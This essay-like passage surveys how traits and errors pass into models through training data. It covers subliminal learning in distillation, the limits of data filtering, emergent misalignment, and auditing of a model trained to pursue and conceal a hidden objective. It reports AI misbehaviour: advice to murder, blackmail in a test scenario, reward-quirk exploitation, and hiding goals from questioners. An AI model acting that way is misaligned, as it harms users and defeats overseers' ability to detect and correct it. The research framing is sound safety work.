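### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Developers often use distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student can pick up a teacher's habits from outputs unrelated to those habits. They told a teacher to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". Then they trained a student on these sequences, which contained no reference to the animal.

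*Nature* published the work in April 2026. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that a student model whose teacher model had a preference for owls named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% otherwise. Harmful tendencies passed to students in the same way, through data that looked completely harmless. One such student gave the advice quoted in the article's title.

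The effect appears only if teacher and student start from the same base model, or from closely matched ones. A simplified calculation shows why. Let Δ be the small change to the parameters that gives the teacher its trait, and let g(x) be the gradient of the model's output for an input x. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g(x) · Δ. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by:

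step = η × (g(x) · Δ) × g(x)

The dot product of this step with Δ tells whether the student has moved towards the trait:

step · Δ = η × (g(x) · Δ)²

A square is never negative, so the student moves towards the trait or stays where it is, whatever x is about. The result doesn't hold for a student with a different base model, because its gradients are different. The calculation gives the direction of the change but not its size, which could be too small to matter.

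The owl teacher had an extra instruction rather than altered parameters. But in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in two open models that such an instruction acts much like a single list of numbers added to the model's activations, and that this list carries the trait to the student.

It is less clear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but they trained these through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose its training procedure. If LoRA is necessary, the risk is lower for developers who train all of a model's parameters.

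A search that started from a model's answer about owls would find no mention of owls in the teacher's numbers. Developers could compare these numbers with another teacher's and might find that some are over-represented, but nothing would connect those numbers with owls. Recording which model wrote each training document, and treating the author as a feature, would help more. Developers could then retrain without one teacher's documents and see whether the trait disappears. They can also choose a teacher with a different base model from the student's.

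### Traits spread over many documents

Traits can transfer even when the teacher and student have different base models. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) collected answers from Gemma 3 27B to 20,000 ordinary requests. Gemma is prone to despair when users keep telling it that it is wrong. Conmy removed every request or answer with even slight negative emotion, 1,011 in all, and trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a model from a different company, on the rest.

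A language model then rated the student's replies from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10. The average was 0.68, higher than for a student of Llama 3.1 70B. Stricter filtering, which removed 1,988 documents, lowered the average only to 0.63. These scores are low, and most of the emotional replies were mild, but removing the documents that plainly showed the trait did not eliminate it.

A second experiment gave a larger effect. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, actively denied about 44% of the documented facts in a test on subjects that the Chinese government censors. The student, a small Llama model, denied about 1% before training and about 35% afterwards, even though Conmy had removed the only four documents on those subjects from the set of 20,000. A search from a false statement about Tiananmen would have returned those four documents, but removing them did not stop the student from learning to deny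 the facts.

Conmy does not know what carried the trait. Early follow-up work by other researchers suggests that it may have been general political content. If so, a scan could count such content, but only if someone first thought to look for it.

Student models do not inherit all of their teacher's traits. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher, which was about 45 points more censored on China-sensitive questions than on matched control questions. Students trained on its answers for financial reasoning stayed at the same level of censorship as the untouched American base model. The study comes from CTGT, a company that promotes its own finance models on the same page, so it has an interest in this result. The subject of the training data may also explain why the result differs from Conmy's, because Conmy's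 requests covered everything people ask a chat model and these were about finance.

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested filtering on habits that no one had planted. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on about 25,000 of its published SFT examples and picked seven habits, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. They tried four ranking methods, from a language model that read every document to gradient-based influence estimates. For every habit except refusing harmful requests, filtering generally worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

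In the data Rosser and Lee studied, only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the examples did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less. A corpus scan could easily have counted the bold markers, but when Rosser and Lee deleted them from every example, the model used bold in as many answers as before.

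The results suggest that the model had already learned most of these habits and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. In support of this, training on coding problems alone produced all the habits except refusal, though some more weakly. Alternatively, every example may contribute a little. The experiment only approximated the real training, using LoRA and about 1% of the data, so a full training run might respond differently to filtering.

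### Finding a thinly spread trait with gradients

In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to find such a trait without knowing what it was. They used data from an earlier project, Phantom Transfer, in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answers ordinary requests. The figures below come from the available account of their results, Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026). That account is a summary written by a language model, so the figures need checking against the original.

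The hidden preferences were for Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. Each set contained 4,000 answers from the biased teacher, none of which explicitly mentioned the subject of the preference, and an unbiased counterpart to each answer. Gemma 3 12B was both the teacher and the student.

The GradDiff method uses gradients, which reflect both what a document contains and how it would change the model. Nobody has to suggest a feature beforehand. For the four sets, it pointed to US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. An alternative method, ActDiff, produced less recognisable themes.

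Any program can count British spellings, so the trait in this case seems to have left visible marks that the filter missed, and GradDiff could supply a corpus scan with the candidate feature it lacked. But the unbiased twins made the task much easier, and developers with an ordinary corpus have no copy without the fault to compare it with.

The researchers also measured how well several methods choose which documents to replace. These included MAGIC, an attribution method that traces each document's effect through the whole training run, and SwapMagic, their own variant. In one test, the student mentioned the subject 63% of the time before they replaced 1% of the biased answers with their twins, and less often afterward. In the reverse test, they put biased answers into half of a clean corpus.

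| How the documents were chosen | Mention rate after replacing 1% of biased answers | Mention rate after making half of a clean corpus biased |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| Language model as judge | 54% | 5% |
| At random | 61% | 0% |

Replacing about 40 well-chosen answers out of 4,000 halved the effect, while a random half of the biased answers produced no effect. A scan measures only counts, and here the count of biased documents was a poor guide to what the student learned.

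These results are good, but the researchers call the test unrealistically favourable, and the methods were slow and expensive. Their first attempts in more realistic settings failed.

### Causes that do not resemble the error

A model may also learn a trait from documents whose obvious fault is different from that trait. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on answers that contained insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

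Suppose a user asks such a model how to settle a quarrel with a neighbour, and it recommends poisoning the neighbour's dog. The developers search the corpus for similar text. Exact search matches phrases about neighbours and dogs, BM25 ranks documents by the same words, and an encoder finds advice about quarrels. All three return ordinary, harmless conversations about neighbours and leave the code files near the bottom of the list.

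CodeTracer could rely on unsafe logic that the planted files shared with the bad output, and Help Net Security reports that it remained accurate even among eight million ordinary files. It would have no shared logic to rely on when tracing advice about a dog back to insecure code.

Counting insecure code would not have predicted the misalignment either. Models trained on insecure code presented as educational did not become misaligned. Both this dataset and the one that caused misalignment contained the vulnerabilities, so the difference came from the context in which the assistant supplied them. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also describe the effect in Qwen2.5 models as "method-conditional", which is another reason not to expect to predict it from the corpus alone.

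Searching for the general character of the behaviour can work better than searching for text like the flagged answer. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made it misaligned. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it chose and retrained the model.

| Method of choosing | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
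|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based influence | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a classifier on activations) | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The judge did best, probably because risky financial advice looks bad to any reader told to watch for bad influences. The cause also made up half the corpus, a much larger share than developers can normally expect.

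Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, change the attribution method instead. They argue that starting from a single test example can bias the result, so they estimate each document's influence on a concept inside the model, such as "evil". They tested this on models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and other flawed data. Approximate versions ran over 20 times faster than gradient-based methods, but they claim competitive accuracy for these only where the training data and test questions cover similar topics, which is often not the case in emergent misalignment.

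Sometimes a person has to guess which feature of the data is connected to a behavior. Conmy trained a model on answers from Gemma 4 31B, which almost always resorts to blackmail in a test scenario where it discovers an executive's affair. This training raised the model's own blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Earlier researchers had found that requests for role-play were responsible, which Conmy says was not obvious beforehand. Deleting the 844 role-play examples had no effect, but replacing their answers with those of a model that rarely blackmails cut the rate to 8.7%.

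### Missing examples

That difference between deleting and replacing suggests that a model can fail because of what its corpus lacks. Suppose the film classifier marks "So gripping that I slept through it" as positive. The developers search the corpus for "gripping" and find only sincere reviews, nearly all positive and correctly labelled. The word is over-represented among positive reviews, as it should be. The classifier failed because the corpus has no sarcastic reviews, and counting the retrieved documents would not reveal that.

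Lift is undefined for a feature that never occurs in the corpus, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. If no comment on the talk pages had used "gay", Dixon and colleagues could not have calculated a lift for it.

Developers can look for gaps by comparing the corpus with what people send to the finished model. If 3% of users' sentences are sarcastic but only 0.02% of the training reviews are, sarcasm is 150 times as common in use as in training. To find this gap, developers must either think to check for sarcasm or group both collections by similarity and look for groups with almost no training examples. A flagged example with no close neighbours in the corpus is another sign of a gap. But this check can miss sarcasm, because an encoder that does not distinguish sarcasm from sincerity will place a sarcastic sentence among the many examples of sincere praise.

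Conmy's censorship experiment is the closest to a direct test. The corpus had almost nothing on the censored subjects, so Conmy wrote 660 requests about them, which made up about 3% of the enlarged corpus. Training the student on another model's honest answers to these requests reduced its rate of false denials from over 30% to about 5%. The rate rose to 48% when the answers came from the censoring teacher instead.

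Adding the missing examples was therefore a good remedy, but their absence was not the original cause. The Llama model also lacked them before training, yet it denied only about 1% of the facts. Conmy compares such repairs to whack-a-mole because they correct one subject without removing the source of the trait.

### Closed and incomplete corpora

All these difficulties arise even with the whole corpus at hand. Most people who find an error in a chat model have much less.

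| Material | OLMo 3 | Gemma 3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training text | Public | Not public | Not public |
| SFT and preference data | Public | Not public | Not public |
| Responses written during reinforcement learning | Not public (prompts and rewards are) | Not public | Not public |
| Model parameters | Public | Public | Not public |

Outsiders can run a full scan of the training data for OLMo 3, up to its last stage of training, and for a few other models with published data, such as Pythia. They can also search other public collections, including HH-RLHF and the web text that infini-gram indexes. A company may have trained on similar text, but using counts from a public collection to estimate what is in the company's corpus is only a guess. With Gemma 3, outsiders can edit inputs and inspect activations but have no training data to scan. With GPT-6 Astra, they can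 only send inputs and read the outputs.

Outside researchers don't see all of a model's output. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, explains that users normally see final answers, tool interactions and summaries of the reasoning, while the company protects the reasoning itself. In an internal test, attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI is concerned that others could use the full reasoning to copy dangerous abilities without the safeguards. The same protection also keeps the reasoning from outside researchers who are looking for the origin of an error.

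Developers can also scan the wrong part of their own corpus. Before SFT, OLMo 3 trains on 100 billion tokens that include instructions and worked reasoning. If it learned a habit from that data, as Rosser and Lee suspect, even a perfect scan of the SFT data would miss the source.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text, so developers can search that text afterwards only if they save the responses. If they also save each response's reward, they can make comparisons like the one OpenAI made for "goblin".

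Two newer methods work without the corpus. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. Their method requires both the original model and the fine-tuned one. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned many models to have known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes all of them describe what they learned. The add-on also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways.

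Both methods can suggest what to look for, but neither gives a count by class or identifies the responsible documents. They also concern fine-tuning, so they may miss a habit learned from the original training text.

### What a negative result means

A scan may find nothing because it has too little data, as with the rare words in the email example. Suppose a word occurs in 100 film reviews, half of all reviews are positive, and the developers test 28,000 words with the Bonferroni correction, which requires a z of about 5. The standard deviation of the share is 5 percentage points, so the scan flags the word only if at least 75 of the 100 reviews are positive. If the people who collected the data favoured positive reviews with the word, so that the expected share was 65%, the test would miss it about 98% of the time.

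The interval for the lift shows how large an imbalance remains possible. If 52 of the 100 reviews are positive, the 95% interval for the positive share is about 42% to 62%, so the lift could be as high as 1.2. With 10,000 such reviews and the same share, the upper limit would be about 1.06. A sample of 100 is therefore too small to rule out an imbalance that a model could learn, while 10,000 reviews would give good evidence that the word has no large imbalance.

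A negative scan supports only the conclusion that the features the developers counted were not out of proportion in the documents they searched, to within the precision of the counts. Even a narrow interval for one word does not cover the same word in an earlier stage of training, or an untested combination of words. The model may also react to a balanced word for other reasons, as the first public version of Perspective API did to "bisexual".

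## Why practitioners treat the scan as a required check, and where it is one

Developers who know how much a scan can miss still have good reason to run one. A scan takes much less compute than retraining, so it makes sense to count features first and retrain only for those that still look suspicious.

A scan can also point developers to something they can correct. Dixon and colleagues could tell from template sentences alone that their classifier mishandled the word "gay", but they needed the counts to work out which harmless comments to add. OpenAI compared responses with and without goblins and found a reward that it could remove.

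Practitioners are persuaded most by the argument that some serious faults hardly affect a model's test scores. Two 2019 studies of image classifiers show how serious these faults can be.

### A source tag and a surgical pen

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare object-recognition models. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two such models in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image and adds up the evidence from them. The other was a deep neural network already trained on a much larger collection.

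The researchers divided each model's score for an image among its pixels and displayed the pixel values as a heatmap. For pictures of horses, the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older model's heatmaps highlighted the bottom left corner, where some pictures had a tag naming their source. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright mark.

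About 20% of the horse pictures had the tag. When the researchers erased it from one picture, the older model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's answer stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older model classified the car as a horse.

The test scores barely showed this. The table shows average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with the animal above pictures without it.

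| Animal | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Cat | 59.9% | 81.1% |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Cow | 47.6% | 61.1% |
| Bird | 45.9% | 80.8% |
| Dog | 42.3% | 76.2% |

Anyone who looked only at the row for horses would have thought the two models were about equally good. The older model was 13 to 35 points behind on every other animal, which in hindsight was a clue. The tag can't explain all of the older model's success with horses, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Many of the untagged pictures came from riding competitions, and the model had learned to look for the hurdles.

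According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, nobody noticed the tags for almost a decade. Yet a person who looked at 20 horse pictures chosen at random would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.8²⁰). Presumably people did see the tags and thought nothing of them. Counting the tags in each class would have been simple, but someone first had to think of a tag as a feature, and in this case the heatmaps prompted the researchers to look.

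The neural network also had a fault. It needed square images, so the researchers had filled the missing space by repeating the pixels at the edge of each photograph. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue stripes, and the network had learned to use them. The stripes were not in the original photographs, so a scan of those files would have missed them. To catch such features, developers need to scan the examples as the model received them.

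The other study concerns skin cancer. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before an operation. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affected a neural network trained on more than 120,000 images and approved for sale in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, and also cropped the ink out of the marked photographs.

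| Images | Melanomas recognised | Harmless moles wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. The AUC fell much less, probably because every lesion in the second set had ink, which raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike and barely changed their ranking. In a clinic where doctors mark only some lesions, a marked mole could easily score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

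Cropping isolates the effect of the ink less well than adding ink does. It reduced false alarms well below the number for unmarked skin, so either something else around the moles had also caused false alarms or the closer view helped the network.

This experiment is strong evidence that the network used the ink, which it plainly should not have done. But the study did not establish that ink was over-represented among the melanomas in the training corpus. The researchers say only that such an imbalance "may have" caused the association. Lapuschkin and colleagues did inspect the data, but only after heatmaps had made them suspicious. Both studies show that a model can score well while using a bad rule, but they are weaker evidence that a routine scan would have exposed the rule.

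### The check as a custom

The scan is not an established custom, since developers do not consistently run it after a warning of this kind. The checklist for surgical data described earlier asks clinicians to flag implausible variables and test whether they are associated with the labels. But *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a later study of skin cancer, kept pictures with surgical markings even though its authors knew about the earlier result.

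Their reason was that the earlier network had mistaken marked moles for melanomas, and their collection contained no harmless moles. Their model had to separate invasive melanomas, which had grown into deeper layers of skin, from those that had not. They did mention a theoretical risk that doctors might outline thicker, more suspicious melanomas. Those belong to the invasive class, so the model could still have used the ink to tell the classes apart. Counting the marked pictures in each class would take an afternoon and would show whether invasive melanomas were marked more often.

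OpenAI's check for verbal habits also began in response to complaints. The scan seems to be something careful developers do once they suspect a problem. A developer who skips it may be criticised for poor work, but that does not make the scan a requirement.

### The check as a condition of publishing a dataset

Researchers who publish datasets come closer to treating the check as required. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) presents about 5,000 statements that link two events, such as an action and its likely effect. Experts marked each statement as plausible or implausible, and models are asked to do the same. Fang and colleagues write that it was "necessary" to check for words that give away the answer.

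The researchers used the z-test of Gardner and colleagues with the Bonferroni correction, and took each label's share of the whole set as its base rate. The test flagged 83 of 3,852 words, about 2%. Because the flagged words were not very frequent, the researchers concluded that these words did not significantly affect the set's quality.

The 2% is less reassuring than it sounds. About 78% of the statements are implausible, which leaves little room for a word to exceed the base rate. If a word occurs n times and every statement containing it is implausible, its z is:

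z = (1 − 0.78) / √(0.78 × 0.22 / n) = √(n × 0.22 / 0.78)

With 3,852 tests at a significance level of 0.01, a word needs a z of about 4.6, so it has to occur about 75 times before the test can flag it for this label. Fang and colleagues tested every word with at least 20 occurrences. A word that occurred between 20 and about 75 times could therefore have appeared only in implausible statements without being flagged.

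The check also covered only the statements for evaluating models. The training corpus is separate, and the way it was built leaves it open to the same fault. Its plausible examples come from existing knowledge bases, while its implausible ones are random samples from a larger collection that includes other material. Any difference in wording between these sources could help a model guess the label. An evaluation set with few clues is useful because such guessing works less well on it, but it can't show what the model learned in training.

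Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, collected 75 datasets that others had published for training and testing programs to detect false claims. They assessed the quality of 45. For each dataset with suitable text and labels, they took the 40 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as "the", and trained a simple classifier to predict from these words alone whether a text was true or false. A dataset failed if the classifier did far better than random guessing.

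Twelve datasets failed, including TruthSeeker2023, in which nearly all tweets that mentioned a politician were labeled "false", with Donald Trump as the only partial exception. Tweets with "vaccines" or "pfizer" were consistently labeled false, and tweets with "marijuana" or "wealth" were always labeled true. A model trained on this dataset could learn to label any tweet about a politician false.

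Unlike the z-test, the classifier combines words, so it can detect clues that are weak individually, and it gives one result for a whole dataset. But it ignores every word outside the top 40, and researchers must judge what counts as "far better".

They also ran the test with dates instead of words. If researchers collect true stories in one month and false ones in another, the date predicts the label, and so does any mention of an event in the news at the time. Two collections of tweets, Twitter15 and Twitter16, failed both tests badly. Most datasets do not include dates, so nobody can run the date test on them.

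Thibault and colleagues recommend that every paper proposing a detection method examine the quality of its data and evaluation, which they call an "indispensable" part of future research. All twelve datasets that failed were already in circulation, which is good evidence that publication did not depend on passing such a test.

### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a legal requirement to scan training data. It covers the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, which are systems for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and systems that are part of certain regulated products listed in Annex I.

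Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, training, validation and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and developers must manage them in a way that suits the system's purpose. Davenport (2025), who leads the European working group on standards for Article 10, quotes these main duties in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The European Commission's *Article 10* summary includes bias among the matters that data management should address.

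Points (f) and (g) of the second paragraph set out the duty concerning bias. According to the introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, providers of high-risk systems must establish practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

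A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The duty therefore falls on the company that provides a recruitment program, while an employer who only uses the program has no duty under Article 10 to examine its training data.

A corpus scan would be a sensible way to meet part of this duty, but the duty doesn't require one. A provider could confirm that the data include enough people from each group without counting features by class or starting from a flagged example. However, a provider that had received complaints about a particular error would find it hard to justify checking only overall proportions.

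The scope is also narrower than a reader of this field might expect:

- A network that diagnoses skin cancer may well count as high-risk because it is a medical device. Reliance on ink could harm patients, so its provider would arguably have to look for it.
- A program that confuses horses with source tags threatens nobody's health or rights, unless someone builds it into a high-risk system.
- Annex III does not list the moderation of online comments, so Article 10 would probably not apply to a toxicity classifier like the one that penalised "gay".
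- The models behind chat assistants come under separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 10 becomes relevant when a company uses one in a high-risk system.
- The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, which covers much of the work on datasets like SNLI and CKBP v2.

Even for high-risk systems, the duty does not apply yet. The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, it delayed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for the purposes in Annex III, to December 2, 2027, and by 12 months for the products in Annex I, to August 2, 2028. The European Union gives late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay.

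The duty may also be narrower for some products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the new text, includes a provision that lets the European Commission limit several requirements, including Article 10, where other product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify those cases.

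Another change makes scans easier without requiring them. To check whether a classifier's training labels differ between ethnic groups, developers need to know people's ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It also lets providers of high-risk systems start this work before their own duty begins.

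None of the rules described here requires anyone to start from a flagged error, search the training corpus and count features by class. Colleagues may expect researchers to do this, and from December 2027 some companies will have to examine their data for harmful bias, using a method they choose.

### Should developers test the behaviour instead?

Some would say the law is right to leave the method open, because testing a model's behaviour measures the harm directly. The 58 false alarms in the skin study matter to patients whatever the training corpus contained. A scan, however, may flag a feature that the model ignores. If developers can run only one check before releasing a model, they should test its behaviour.

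A compulsory scan could even do harm by giving false assurance. Developers who had to file a report would be tempted to count single words, find nothing and stop. Thibault and colleagues found that two datasets, DeFaktS and FakeCovid, passed the tests for both words and dates, yet more than a quarter of the claims in each may be impossible to judge because they are too vague or leave out essential context. A model that scores well on such claims may have learned a shortcut that neither test covers.

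These are good objections to relying on a scan alone, but behavioural tests have a similar weakness because they cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. The skin study found the effect of ink because its researchers already suspected it. A program can count every word in a corpus without anyone suspecting a particular word first, and developers can use the counts to help choose which edits to test. Behavioural tests also don't show where a fault came from, and developers who don't know the source may correct only the symptom.

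An experiment on auditing illustrates the difference between seeing a behaviour and knowing its cause. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a language model that it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They trained it in three stages:

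1. The model read invented documents about 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or needless decimal places.
2. It learned from pairs of responses in which the preferred one exploited more of these quirks.
3. It learned to conceal that it was doing so.

Before the third stage, another language model could often get the model to reveal its objective by questioning it. After that stage, the model almost never revealed it, even when the questioner knew the secret. An auditor could still have noticed the film recommendations and the decimal places, but the questioning no longer explained them.

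The training data contained the explanation, because the invented documents describe the quirks openly. A search for text about film recommendations in responses would probably have found them. One autoencoder feature was active both in these documents and when the model exploited a quirk, so it might also have served as a query. But the researchers tested questioning and autoencoders, not corpus searches, and were unsure whether finding this feature would have helped an audit team. The case is also unusually favourable to corpus searching, since an ordinary corpus rarely contains documents that explain the model's faults. The result supports giving auditors access to training data, but it doesn't measure how much they would gain.

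Developers can best guard against false assurance by reporting a scan's limits along with its result. For CKBP v2, one such limit is that the test could link a word to implausible statements only if the word occurred at least 75 times.

When someone has flagged a serious error and the developers hold the corpus, a scan takes so little work that a reasonable rule would make them explain why they didn't run one. Requiring the same scan before every release, with no error to start from, would mostly produce long lists of words that developers have much less reason to read.
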